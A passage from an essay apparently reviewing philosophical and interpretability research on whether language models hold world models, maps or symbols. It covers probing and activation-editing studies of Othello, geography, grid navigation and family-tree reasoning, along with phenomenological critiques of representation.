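Brown extends this to language models. Their activation spaces map the patterns in human writing, and because writing contains so much knowledge of the world, they also map the world indirectly. Brown says that if Churchland is right, the activation space is the model's world model.

Under Churchland's account, networks qualify as having maps too easily. A network whose activations change gradually as its inputs change will put similar inputs close together, regardless of how it uses them later. The account does little to identify which of these distances affect the rest of the network.

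Guest and Martin have a more basic objection, borrowed from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who remarked that a recipe for cake can't list a cache among the ingredients. A paper map helps only someone who can read it. If a rat finds its way with an inner map, something in the rat has to read the map, and that reader seems to need the ability that the map was meant to explain. Giving the reader its own map only repeats the problem. Guest and Martin argue that place cells don't solve it either, because their firing also needs explaining. They find that "cognitive map" is often used as another name for navigation or for the hippocampus. Unlike Dreyfus, who denied that skilled action needs inner maps, they mainly object to treating the map as the explanation.

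The regress ends if the reader is simple enough. A mechanism can calculate the distance from Alder to Elm from their coordinates by subtracting, squaring, adding and taking a root, without a map of its own. The wave of activity in the place-cell models is also a simple reader. But Guest and Martin are right that a theory has to specify the reader, and much of the evidence on neural networks doesn't. A linear probe that recovers latitude from a model's activations reads the map, but this doesn't show that anything in the model does.

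### Why a correspondence is not enough

A *structural correspondence* is a pairing of internal states with external things that preserves a pattern of relations. Suppose that R is a relation among internal states and S a relation among things in the world. A pairing *f* preserves the pattern if, for any two states *v*₁ and *v*₂,

R(*v*₁, *v*₂) holds exactly when S(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂)) holds.

The four-unit patterns for the towns have this property, because the distances between the patterns are proportional to the distances between the towns. R needn't be the same relation as S, so differences between activations can correspond to distances, dates or degrees of kinship. In practice, researchers accept an approximate match.

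Such correspondences are everywhere. For example, four activations with the values 0.2, 0.7, 1.1 and 3.0 can be matched in order with four towns ranked by population, four kings by date of birth or four planets by distance from the sun. Any four different numbers can be paired with any four ranked things in this way. If correspondence were enough for representation, these activations would represent the towns, the kings, the planets and many other things.

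A match is even easier to find in a large activation space, because with thousands of dimensions a linear probe can nearly always fit four patterns to any four locations, including false ones. Testing the probe on new places rules out this kind of accident, but Williams describes a subtler problem, which is that language has its own structure, and that structure may resemble the world's. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that similarities among colours modestly matched similarities among language models' activations for colour words. The models might be using facts about colour, or only facts about which words occur in the same contexts as "turquoise" and "navy".

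The same worry applies to geography. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) cites early research by Max Louwerse and colleagues, which found that the statistics of word use encode the positions of real places and of places in *The Lord of the Rings*. Middle-earth is fictional, so that map can only have come from the text.

Williams therefore adds two tests, drawing on Nicholas Shea's work. One, *causal sensitivity*, requires that the network's later processing respond to the relations between its internal states. Shea imagines that neurons differ slightly in colour and that their shades happen to match some pattern in the world. Nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so they don't represent that pattern. Changing a single activation and watching the output doesn't quite test causal sensitivity, because it may show only that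 later processing responds to that state, not to its relations with others.

*Success relevance* requires that the system do better because the internal structure matches the external one. Distances in a frog's neural activation space might happen to match distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those neural distances, the match doesn't help it catch flies.

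### From countries to capitals

Williams's main example of causal sensitivity comes from a 2024 study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They gave language models a prompt that named Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a particular vector to the current activation pattern. The pattern favoured "Poland" as the output before the addition and "Warsaw" after it. When the researchers added the same vector in other prompts, the models tended to output "Beijing" instead of "China" and "Mogadishu" instead of "Somalia".

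In a simplified two-dimensional space, France might be at (1, 2) and Paris at (4, 3), so the vector from France to Paris is (3, 1). If Poland is at (2, 5), adding the same vector leads to (5, 6), which should be Warsaw. If this worked for every country, the capitals would form a shifted copy of the pattern of countries.

Adding the vector didn't work for every country. It had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it moved the right capital up the model's list of likely outputs but not to the top. The method failed less often for other relations, such as turning a verb into its past tense.

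Even the successes don't show that the model compares positions. Williams suggests that a model might calculate the step from France to Paris and then take the same step from Poland, but calls this somewhat speculative. The vector might instead act as an instruction to name the capital, like the function vectors that researchers found in symbolic puzzles. Later processing could then retrieve each capital separately, even if the capitals' positions weren't a shifted copy of the countries' positions.

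To test for success relevance, Williams proposes an experiment on countries whose capital may not be the city most often mentioned with them. "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". A researcher could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment helps the model more. The model's training determines what counts as help, which Williams illustrates by imagining that Poland changed its capital.

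Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023 with two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used probes to find the directions for latitude and longitude, then pushed the activations for each city away from its true coordinates. The models got much worse at naming each city's country. Pushing the activations closer to the true coordinates helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already near their best. This is good evidence that the directions matter, but they didn't compare the effect with that of disturbing the word statistics, so the rival explanation is still possible.

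### Three strengths of claim

The phrase "world model" covers claims of very different strength:

- A *local readout of state* means that the network has, and preferably uses, information about the present situation, such as which disc is on a particular square.
- A *globally coherent map* means that these pieces of information fit together. Different routes to the same place lead to the same internal state, and a change in one place has the right consequences elsewhere.
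- A *model that can be run offline* lets the network try out possible actions internally and choose among the results before acting, as in the place-cell models of route planning.

A satellite navigation system that shows only the current street name has a local readout. It needs a street map to represent the streets coherently, and a route finder to plan a trip. Each of these parts has to be built separately. Similarly, evidence that a neural network has one of these capacities doesn't show that it has the next.

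### Othello, places and taxis: the work before 2025

The best-known early evidence comes from Othello-GPT, the small transformer that learned to propose legal Othello moves from lists of moves alone. In Othello, a player has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between a new disc and one of their own already on the board, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, but the lists don't include colours.

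In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to read the board from the activations of a model trained on Othello moves. Linear probes misread about a fifth of the squares, while probes with a hidden layer misread fewer than 2%. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white, but the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes trained to detect "mine" and "theirs" were almost perfect, so when a probe fails, it may have been trained to detect the wrong property.

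Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from black to white. They then counted the errors in the model's proposed moves, judged by what would be legal on the edited board. The average was about 2.6 errors without the edit and about 0.1 with it. This worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, so the model can't have been recalling similar games.

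These edits are strong evidence that the model uses a local readout. They are weaker evidence for a map, because they changed what was on a square, not the relations between squares. The model may store which squares lie in a line in the weights that read the board, without reflecting this in the distances between activation patterns.

In 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager studied how Othello-GPT works out the board and found what they called a "bag of heuristics". Many units apply a narrow rule, such as one for a move on a particular square when certain neighbouring squares are occupied, whereas a person would use one rule for captures anywhere on the board. The result of the edits still stands, because many narrow rules can together produce a usable map. But the finding suggests that the map could have gaps where no rule applies.

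*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, a 2023 paper by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, extended the question from games to the real world. For the largest Llama-2 model, linear probes explained about 90% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, but less than half for places within New York City. Other probes recovered dates, such as when historical figures died. When Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probes without data from one country, the probes tended to put that country in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Part of a probe's accuracy can therefore come from learning which country a place belongs to. These results support the view that location can be read out from a model's activations, and Chen and colleagues' edits give some reason to think that models use that information.

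In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether transformers learn a coherent map by training them on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The turns the models proposed were nearly always possible. If such a model has a coherent map, it should accept exactly the same continuations after any two journeys that have reached the same junction on the way to the same destination. The models often failed this test. The street plan that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes included streets that don't exist, some of which ran over others. A model trained on shortest routes quickly went wrong when it was forced to take detours.

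There were two encouraging exceptions. Models trained on random journeys formed more accurate maps than those trained on efficient ones, and an Othello model trained on random games did well on the same tests. Efficient drivers avoid most wrong turnings, so their journeys contain little information about where those turnings lead.

### Orbits and forces

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. Newton explained such orbits by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

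F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

The researchers trained the model a little further to predict these forces. If it had organised what it had learned about orbits around Newton's law, it should have needed few examples to predict them correctly. But its predictions fitted a formula with no physical meaning, and the formula changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

This is evidence that the transformer didn't represent forces, but it may still have had a map of the planets' positions, much as Kepler described their orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. A model without the forces can't be relied on when something new happens, such as the arrival of another planet. A network can be coherent within its training data and still have the wrong model of what produces the data.

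### Exploration and coordinates

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) looked inside models to study the difference between wandering and efficient travel. They trained copies of the smallest GPT-2 on grids of 4 × 4 junctions. Each junction had a random two-letter name, and the names changed from one training sequence to the next so that the models couldn't memorise them. A walk might begin *aq* EAST *px* SOUTH *rt* WEST *mo* NORTH. The next name has to be *aq*, because the four moves lead back to the start. To predict it, a model has to keep track of position in some way.

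The foraging model learned to predict each step of random walks 120 steps long. A second model learned to produce the shortest path between two junctions after reading a walk that visited each of the 16 junctions once. The researchers then trained a copy of the second model further on shortest paths that followed random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

| Model | Result on larger, 5 × 5 grids | Does it go on needing the direction words? |
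|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 98.3% of next steps correct | Not from layer 8 on |
| Shortest path after a full tour | 3.6% of paths from edge to edge correct | Yes, in all 12 layers |
| Shortest path after further training on random walks | 78% of paths from edge to edge correct | Yes, in all 12 layers |

By the seventh layer of the foraging model, the activation patterns for the junctions formed a visible grid, with one direction for east–west and another for north–south. Linear probes on layer 8 explained about 93% of the variation in the junctions' coordinates. In the last layers, the grouping changed. Junctions at the edge of the grid clustered by which moves were possible there, and the central junctions, where every move is possible, merged into one cluster. This makes sense because the model has to choose a move next.

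For the last column of the table, Baumgartner and colleagues set the activations at all the earlier direction words to zero, starting at a different layer each time, and asked the model to complete loops of 4 to 12 moves. The foraging model almost always failed when the zeroing began in the early layers, but was always right when it began at layer 8 or later. By then the model had evidently combined the moves into a position and no longer needed the direction words. In the shortest-path models, performance recovered only gradually as the zeroing began later. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep recalculating their position from the directions.

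The foraging model didn't always use its map. After two or three steps it was always right, largely because it tended to backtrack, which is always possible. Its accuracy fell to 71% after about 11 steps and rose above 96% after 30, as it stopped backtracking and had seen enough of the grid. One network can evidently use a rule of thumb when it has little information and a map when it has more.

The foraging model is the clearest case here of a globally coherent map, though the map covers a tiny world. Whether exploration produced the map is less certain, because the models' feedback also differed. The foraging model trained on every step of its walks, while the shortest-path models received feedback only on the paths they produced, so their training did not directly reward predicting what lay around each junction. A fairer comparison would give both models the same kind of feedback and vary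 only the journeys.

### Space in ordinary language models

Models trained for a single task may have little in common with a general language model, so Tehenan and colleagues studied a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, using sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes recovered the spatial relations almost perfectly. They then asked whether the directions combine as they do on a map, so that "above" plus "right" gives the direction for "diagonally above and to the right".

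In the model's full activation space, the sum and the diagonal pointed about 67° apart on average, which is a poor match. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which keeps only the few dimensions along which a set of points varies most, and the angle fell to about 6°. The model may well encode spatial information in a small part of its activation space, alongside many other things. But the reduction discards most of what made the patterns differ, so the smaller angle doesn't show how well the directions combine in the full space that the model uses.

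To test whether the model uses these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added one of them just before the model answered a question about where an object was. The answer changed to match in 74.3% of trials on average. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and only 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder because it consists of several tokens, but that can't explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse.

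The edits could have succeeded even if the model has no map, because a direction that makes it output "above" might just promote that word. A stronger test would be to move the cup and then ask the model where it is relative to a third object that wasn't part of the edit. Tehenan and colleagues studied only fixed arrangements and didn't look at distances, rotation or movement.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also covered movement. It tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three kinds of problem, in English, Chinese and Arabic. The models had to work out the relation between two objects that the text linked only through other objects, the direction a person would face after several turns, or the final position after a series of movements from a given starting point. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

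Linear probes explained up to about 40% of the variation in relative and final positions, mostly in the middle layers or somewhat later. They recovered essentially nothing about which way the person was facing, and the models did little better than chance on questions about facing direction. When An and colleagues replaced middle-layer activations in the movement problems with activations for a different position, the Qwen model's answers shifted towards that position. The same replacement had little effect in the final layers.

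Information that a probe can read from a model's activations doesn't necessarily help the model answer questions. The activations of one Llama model contained about as much readable information on position as Qwen's, but the model answered no more than 4% of the English questions correctly. That is so far below chance that it probably failed to give its answers in the required form.

An and colleagues describe the models' spatial representations as transient and fragmented. The transience seems harmless, because a model's last layers have to produce a word, just as a driver who has decided to turn left only has to make the turn. The fragmentation is a bigger problem for the idea that these models have a single map. Only 12–18% of the spatial features that sparse autoencoders found were shared between different kinds of problem, whereas a person can use the same street map to find a route,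 judge a distance and work out which way to face. Some of this gap may come from the method, since two large autoencoders can find very different features even when they train on the same activations. But the missing representation of facing is also evidence against a single map, and it doesn't depend on autoencoders. Even where a language model tracks relations accurately, it might store them as links between pairs, as Qin and colleagues found for families, without combining them into one map.

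The evidence shows that local information can be read out of ordinary language models and that the models sometimes use it, but not that they have a coherent map. The models tested were fairly small and answered without writing out any reasoning, so larger models may do better.

### Running the map offline

None of these spatial experiments shows a network trying out routes on an inner map before it chooses one. Baumgartner and colleagues found both planning and a stable coordinate system, but in separate models. The shortest-path models could plan on familiar grids but lacked stable coordinates. The foraging model had them, but it was trained and mainly tested on the next step in a walk or the completion of a loop. A model can do both by updating its current position, without comparing possible routes.

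The nearest thing to such evidence comes from chess. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, with the program's separate search procedure switched off. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe could predict the network's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activations at that later move's target square also damaged the network's choice of current move far more than disturbing most other squares did. The network was therefore using information about a future position to choose its current move. It is harder to tell whether it got that information by running through the moves in order or by recognising a familiar pattern that usually ends in a particular way. The network's training also rewarded good chess, whereas a model that learns from random walks gets no reward for reaching a goal.

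## Can one network be distributed, symbolic and map-like at once?

The experiments on symbols and those on maps mostly used different models and tasks, so they don't show whether one mechanism could fit both descriptions. Qin and colleagues gave language models family histories, which are a better test because people can write a family tree as a list of sentences or draw it as a diagram.

### Three people and two facts

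Each prompt contained two facts about three people, such as that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol. The question was about a relationship those facts implied, such as whether Alice is Carol's grandmother. The models had to answer in one word, without worked examples or written reasoning.

Qin and colleagues tested 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Besides family trees, their 14 settings included comparisons of age and height, the positions of buildings, company hierarchies, and genes that switch one another on or off. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters answered reliably in most settings. They still did when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they can't have been relying on associations with names like "Alice".

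While a model reads the two facts, it produces a vector for every token at every layer. The researchers recorded these vectors for two prompts, then replaced some of one prompt's vectors with vectors from the other to make what they call a *mosaic*. They asked the model a question while holding the spliced vectors fixed. Unlike a probe, this method reveals only information that the model can use.

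In the main experiment, the second prompt said that Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve", in all layers. By the time the model reached "Eve", it had already processed the information that Daisy was her mother. If it stores this fact as a tag on Eve's vectors, the tag should move with them, and the model should output that Eve's mother is Daisy. But the vectors may contain only Eve's name and a marker for her place in the story, which is the same as Beth's place in the other story. In that case, Eve should replace Beth as Alice's daughter.

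Gemma 3 27B answered that Eve's mother was Alice, and the splice barely raised the probability of "Daisy". To the researchers' surprise, the model also answered that Eve's daughter was Carol and still treated Alice as Carol's grandmother. The splice had changed only the first of the two mentions of Beth. If the marker recorded word order, the new story would be that Alice has a daughter Eve and Beth has a daughter Carol, so Eve would have no daughter. Eve would also have no daughter if the model had stored two separate mother–daughter pairs connected only by the name "Beth".

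The answers make sense if both mentions of Beth carry the same marker. The model would then have stored three places joined by two links, regardless of who fills the places. When asked for Alice's daughter, it split its probability between Beth and Eve, as we would expect if both names were now attached to the same place. The researchers found similar results in every setting and every model, provided the model could do the task.

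### Adding a name to a role

The simplest way for a vector to contain both a name and a marker is for it to be their sum:

**a**(*n*, *s*) ≈ **φ**<sub>name</sub>(*n*) + **φ**<sub>sym</sub>(*s*)

Here **a**(*n*, *s*) is the activation pattern for the name *n* in the role *s*, and the two terms on the right are the patterns for the name and for the role's marker. If the equation holds, moving a person from one role to another changes the pattern by the same amount for every person.

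To measure this change, Qin and colleagues put the same name in two roles. If Daisy's pattern is (5, 2) as the grandmother in a story and (3, 6) as the granddaughter, subtracting the first from the second cancels the part that represents her name and leaves the *role-swap vector*, (−2, 4). If Alice's pattern as the grandmother in another story is (1, 3), adding the role-swap vector gives (−1, 7), which should be her pattern as the granddaughter. Subtracting the vector from Carol's pattern should make Carol the grandmother.

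When the researchers made both changes, the models in most settings answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped roles. Because neither name had appeared in the stories the vector came from, this is good evidence that the markers are independent of the names. It resembles Li and Webb's result, in which they changed a token's role in small transformers.

The evidence is better in some of the 14 settings than in others. In the two about equivalence, the test is uninformative, because if A equals B and B equals C, swapping A and C makes no difference. The exceptions Qin and colleagues list are the settings about east and west, north and south, and ahead and behind. They suspect the model had copied some information to later tokens, which they hadn't edited. That may be right, but the additive account still has its weakest support in the settings most like Tolman's maze.

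### Links or coordinates?

A model could store each stated relationship as a link between two people and follow the links when asked a question. Or it could give each person a position as it reads, for example putting Alice in generation 0, Beth one generation below her at −1, and Carol at −2. It could then tell that Alice was Carol's grandmother by comparing their positions, without going through Beth.

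To find out which the models do, the test used a second story in which Alice has a *mother* Beth, and Beth has a daughter Carol. This puts Beth in generation 1 and Carol back in generation 0, as Alice's sister. The researchers took the vectors for "has daughter Carol" from this story and put them into the original one. These words are the same in both stories, and only the text before them differs. If the vectors contain just a link from Beth to Carol, the model should still treat Alice as Carol's grandmother. If they contain Carol's position, it should treat Carol as Alice's sister.

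The models generally answered according to the original story, so they seem to have relied mostly on links. A marker that meant "granddaughter" would have to depend on both relationships, but Carol's marker mostly doesn't. It is probably more like an *x* or *y* in algebra, with the family relationships stored in the links.

There were exceptions, mainly with family trees. When the researchers swapped the two stories, so that the original was the one in which Beth was Alice's mother, Gemma 3 27B answered some questions as if Carol were Alice's granddaughter, as positions would predict. With the same spliced vectors, it answered another question as links would predict. It also had trouble answering whether Beth was Carol's mother, though she was in both stories. Positions could explain this too, because Beth's position from one story (1) and Carol's from the other (−2) are three generations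 apart. Qin and colleagues conclude that the model may have both kinds of information available, but they don't know what determines which it uses.

### Planting a false memory

The researchers also studied how a model gets from a name to a marker and back. In a transformer's attention layers, each token's vector produces *keys* and *values*. A key is like the label on a drawer, and a value is like its contents. At each later token, the model uses the keys to select which values to read.

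To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model has to find the marker for Beth, follow a link to her mother's marker, and find the name that goes with it. It therefore needs some stored entries that it can look up by name to get a marker, and others that it can look up by marker to get a name. It should use the name-to-marker entries first.

To test this, Qin and colleagues removed information about names from selected keys and values by replacing each with its average over 100 prompts that used different names. The models could still answer when information about names remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones, but not with the opposite arrangement. In Gemma 3 27B, about 200 keys and values spread over many layers, or 1% of the total, were enough to answer questions about family trees.

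The researchers then replaced the values that led from Alice's marker to her name with values from a story about Daisy. The model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter, but it gave Daisy as Beth's mother. The change affected the answer only when the question went from daughter to mother, so the two answers contradicted each other.

The proposed mechanism predicts both which answer should change and what the new answer should be. However, similar edits had unexpected effects in some other settings, including ones involving speed and compass directions. The 200 keys and values also weren't the only ones the model could use to answer. At some stages of the search, it could answer using either the set the researchers had kept or the set they had removed.

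### Is the title's "map" earned?

The mechanism is distributed, because a name and its marker are patterns over the same units and many layers help retrieve them. It is also symbolic in an important respect, since the markers stay the same when the names change and the model can apply the same procedure to names it has never seen in a family.

The experiments don't show that these markers have all the properties of symbols in a language of thought. Each mosaic combined prompts from the same setting, so we don't know whether the marker for the second person in a family tree could serve the same function in a story about heights. The stories also didn't contain anything like "Beth is the daughter of Alice or Daisy".

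Calling the mechanism a map is harder to justify. The models mostly have to combine "Alice has daughter Beth" with "Beth has daughter Carol", as a system with a list of sentences would. A system with coordinates for the four towns could read off an answer directly.

The false memory doesn't add to the evidence against a map, because the researchers created it by changing how the model got from a marker to a name, and left the links alone. Nobody could draw a family tree in which Beth is Alice's daughter but Alice isn't Beth's mother, but the model's links could still be consistent, just as the maps in an atlas can be when its index has a misprint.

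There is also a good case for the title. The links between markers correspond to relationships between people, and this correspondence is why the model gets the right answers when it follows the links. That roughly meets the conditions Williams added to structural correspondence. The place-cell models of route planning also rely on connections between neighbours, so it would be odd to say that they contain a map and the language models don't. A diagram of an underground railway is a map too, though its distances mean little.

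The title therefore seems accurate in this weak sense, but "graph", meaning points joined by links, would have been more precise. A chain of three people is also a very small graph, with only one route between any two people, so it can't show whether a model would represent two different routes as leading to the same person.

### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information: what it computes and why, what representations and procedure it uses, and what physical mechanism carries out the procedure. A cash register, for example, computes the total of some prices. It may do this by adding decimal digits and carrying, and its mechanism may be gears or transistors. "It carries the one" and "it uses gears" can both be true of the same register because they describe it at different levels.

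The same is true of the family trees. The model computes a relationship that the prompt implies by finding a marker, following links and finding a name, and it carries out these steps by adding vectors and using attention. On this view, the mechanism is distributed and the procedure is symbolic and map-like, so one network can be all three.

Van Gelder disagreed. *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* contrasts the assumption that distribution is "merely an implementation issue" with the view that it marks a fundamental difference between connectionist and symbolic approaches. His definition of distribution suggests one reason for the second view. A symbol should be something a system can move from one structure to another. If a single state represents many things at once, it may have no separate part for each of them that the system could move.

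The role-swap experiment shows that sharing units doesn't always have this consequence. The name and the marker occupy the same units, yet the researchers changed one without changing the other. Van Gelder could reply that the model keeps Alice, Beth and Carol apart by giving each token its own vector, so the whole family isn't stored in a single state. That is true, so these models don't fully test his claim.

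Smolensky's tensor products are a better test, because they encode a whole sentence in one vector. They show that a representation can be both distributed and symbolic, provided that a symbol only has to be recoverable and used, and does not need its own location.

But van Gelder's argument still has some force. If distribution were only an implementation detail, we should be able to describe the procedure without mentioning distribution, except when something breaks. Qin and colleagues call their symbolic description approximate, and they suspect that cognitive systems get much of their flexibility by departing from such descriptions. The mixed answers about Carol and her grandmother may be an example. The symbolic description captures most of what matters if such departures are rare, but if they explain much of what language models do well, it could be accurate for family trees and still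 describe the models poorly in general.

### When too many descriptions fit

Explanations at different levels needn't compete, but two explanations at the same level can conflict and still both fit the evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such conflicts in a network small enough to search thoroughly. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on, or it could check whether only the first is on or only the second is.

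The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85, and the units in each part could be consistently interpreted as logical operations in an average of 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate procedures and looked for units that responded to interventions exactly as each procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

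Larger networks made the problem worse. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement about how the network works, because the same procedure in two different places counts as two explanations. The networks are also tiny, and real language models might be more constrained. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why. The family-tree experiments give some reason for caution. Gemma could retrieve names using either of two separate sets of keys and values, so the location wasn't unique, though both sets may well have served the same procedure.

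*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general challenge. It examines *causal abstraction*, a standard way of testing whether a network implements a particular procedure. Researchers look for a translation between the network's activations and the steps of the procedure. They then change the activations that supposedly correspond to one step, and check whether the output changes as it would if that step of the procedure were changed.

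Researchers usually allow only linear translations, which amount to choosing new directions in activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible translation is allowed, then *any* procedure that solves a task can be matched perfectly to *any* network that solves it, given some further assumptions. The most important is that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Each activation pattern then identifies its input, so a complicated enough translation, like a powerful probe, can compute what the procedure would do and choose activations that produce the right output.

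They showed that this can happen in practice with sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The procedure had one intermediate step, recording the order of the names. With a flexible enough translation, language models with random weights matched the procedure in 100% of tests, though they couldn't do the task at all. A perfect score on such a test is therefore no evidence that a model uses the procedure.

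The best reply is that a translation should also work on cases unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their translations on sentences with new names, the scores were low. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would generalise.

Another reply is to allow only linear translations, whose scores followed the model's actual ability much more closely as it trained. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this restriction by noting that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a step of a procedure non-linearly. Some other networks do, however, such as small ones trained to repeat sequences. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may perform part of the procedure themselves.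 The restriction is a reasonable bet about language models, but testing on new cases is the more important safeguard.

The family-tree experiments do well by this standard. The main mosaics needed no fitted translation, because the researchers only copied vectors or added a difference between them. The role-swap vector also worked on names the researchers hadn't used to calculate it. The search for the 1% of keys and values is more open to the objection, because the researchers scored it on the same prompts they used to guide it.

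Non-uniqueness also matters less when rival descriptions make different predictions. "Distributed" and "symbolic" descriptions needn't, but descriptions based on links and on coordinates predicted different answers to whether Alice was still Carol's grandmother. The models' answers to most questions matched the predictions based on links. Given the exceptions, we may have to accept that a single network uses both links and coordinates.

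## Is "representation" the wrong idea, as phenomenologists argue?

Researchers who describe a network in terms of links, coordinates, symbols or superposed directions all assume that its activation patterns stand for something. Phenomenologists have long denied that skilled human behaviour depends on internal representations of the world. If they are right, and if a trained network is more like a skill than a store of information, researchers have been looking for the wrong kind of thing.

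Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) make the most detailed argument of this kind about neural networks in *An Alternative to Cognitivism*. In the preprint, *Rejecting Cognitivism*, they said that they "reject" the usual interpretation of deep learning. In the milder published version, they only outline a research programme and accept that engineers may still want the older framework for some purposes.

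### Starting from experience

Phenomenologists describe how things appear to the person who experiences them. Edmund Husserl, who founded the tradition, asked philosophers to suspend judgement about whether the external world exists and what it consists of. He called this the *epoché*, or bracketing. Someone who sees a chair sets aside whether it is really there, or made of atoms, and describes the experience of seeing it. That experience is *of* a chair, and Husserl called this directedness toward an object *intentionality*.

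Many neuroscientists hold that when a person sees a chair, light from it reaches the eye, the brain builds a model of what is out there, and the person is aware of the model. In the experience itself, however, the person just sees the chair, with no model in between.

Maurice Merleau-Ponty illustrated the point in 1945 with a blind man's cane. He argued that once the man is used to the cane, he feels the object at its tip. Habit relieves him of the two inferences that the opposing view attributes to him: from the pressure on his hand to the cane's position, and from the cane's position to the object's shape. The habit involves moving as well as perceiving, since he has to move the cane to find anything out.

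This is a convincing description of experience, but it doesn't show that the man made no inference, because an inference he was unaware of wouldn't change his experience. A phenomenologist who has bracketed the facts about nerves and brains can't use them to rule out such an inference.

### Skill without an inner map

Hubert Dreyfus applied these ideas to skill. In his view, when someone learns their way around a city, that knowledge is "sedimented" in how the city looks to them rather than stored as a map. A particular corner may look like the place to turn. Drivers and chess players likewise refine their perception until the situation draws the right response from them.

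Dreyfus thought that adding more facts to the AI programs of his day couldn't solve the problem of determining which facts matter in a given situation. He welcomed neural networks because they seemed to work differently. Each training example changes the weights slightly, and the network keeps no separate record of it. In 2002 he wrote that networks show how the past can affect present perception and action without the brain having to store specific memories.

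Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, think that Dreyfus's criticism of AI now needs revision. Language models often do pick out the relevant facts, at least judging by what they write. His hopes for networks need revision too. Baumgartner and colleagues trained a model on random walks, and it acquired an inner map through the same gradual adjustment that Dreyfus thought made maps unnecessary. Their shortest-path models fit his view better.

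Beckmann and colleagues raise a different objection, that Dreyfus began with how skill feels and ended with a claim about the brain, which bracketing was supposed to leave out. They propose comparing descriptions of experience with trained networks, without involving the brain, and call this method *computational phenomenology*. They add that a similarity between a network and an experience doesn't mean that the network has experiences.

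### The argument against representations in networks

Beckmann and colleagues start with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes marks on a tape. The person who sets one up can give the marks meanings because they have access to both the tape and the world. Cognitivists hold that the mind runs on symbols of the same kind. But nobody can step outside their own mind to check which symbol goes with which thing, so cognitivists have trouble explaining what connects symbols to things.

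The designers of a neural network decide what its inputs and outputs mean, for example that one output unit means "cat". Nobody gives a meaning to the values in between, and the network solves its task anyway, which might suggest that computation doesn't need internal representations. Cognitivists conclude instead that the network must have learned its own symbols. Beckmann and colleagues think cognitivists reach this conclusion more from philosophical habit than from evidence. Running the network on a digital computer doesn't support the cognitivist conclusion, because nobody chose what the in-between values stored in the computer's memory stand for.

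Engineers may object that they use internal activations as representations every day. They take the late-layer activations for an image, called an *embedding*, and feed them to another program that sorts images. Beckmann and colleagues reply that an embedding belongs to one particular image, not to a general property, and that nobody could recover the image from it because indefinitely many images could produce the same embedding. The embedding is a representation for the engineer, who chose to use it as one.

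They also argue that nobody can break a network down into operations on symbols. The strictest kind of breakdown would require every variable and parameter in the network to represent some element of what the network models. Even quite simple networks don't meet this requirement.

Their alternative draws on Merleau-Ponty's idea of sedimentation. Past experiences settle into habits much as particles settle at the bottom of a liquid, and no experience stays separate. Training a network works in a similar way and produces an "artificial optimal grip" on the data, a balance that lets the network do its task. If networks are like habits, we should expect them to be opaque, because people can't see how their own habits work either.

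### Perception, imagination and language

To support the comparison, Beckmann and colleagues look for cases in which networks behave like particular human habits.

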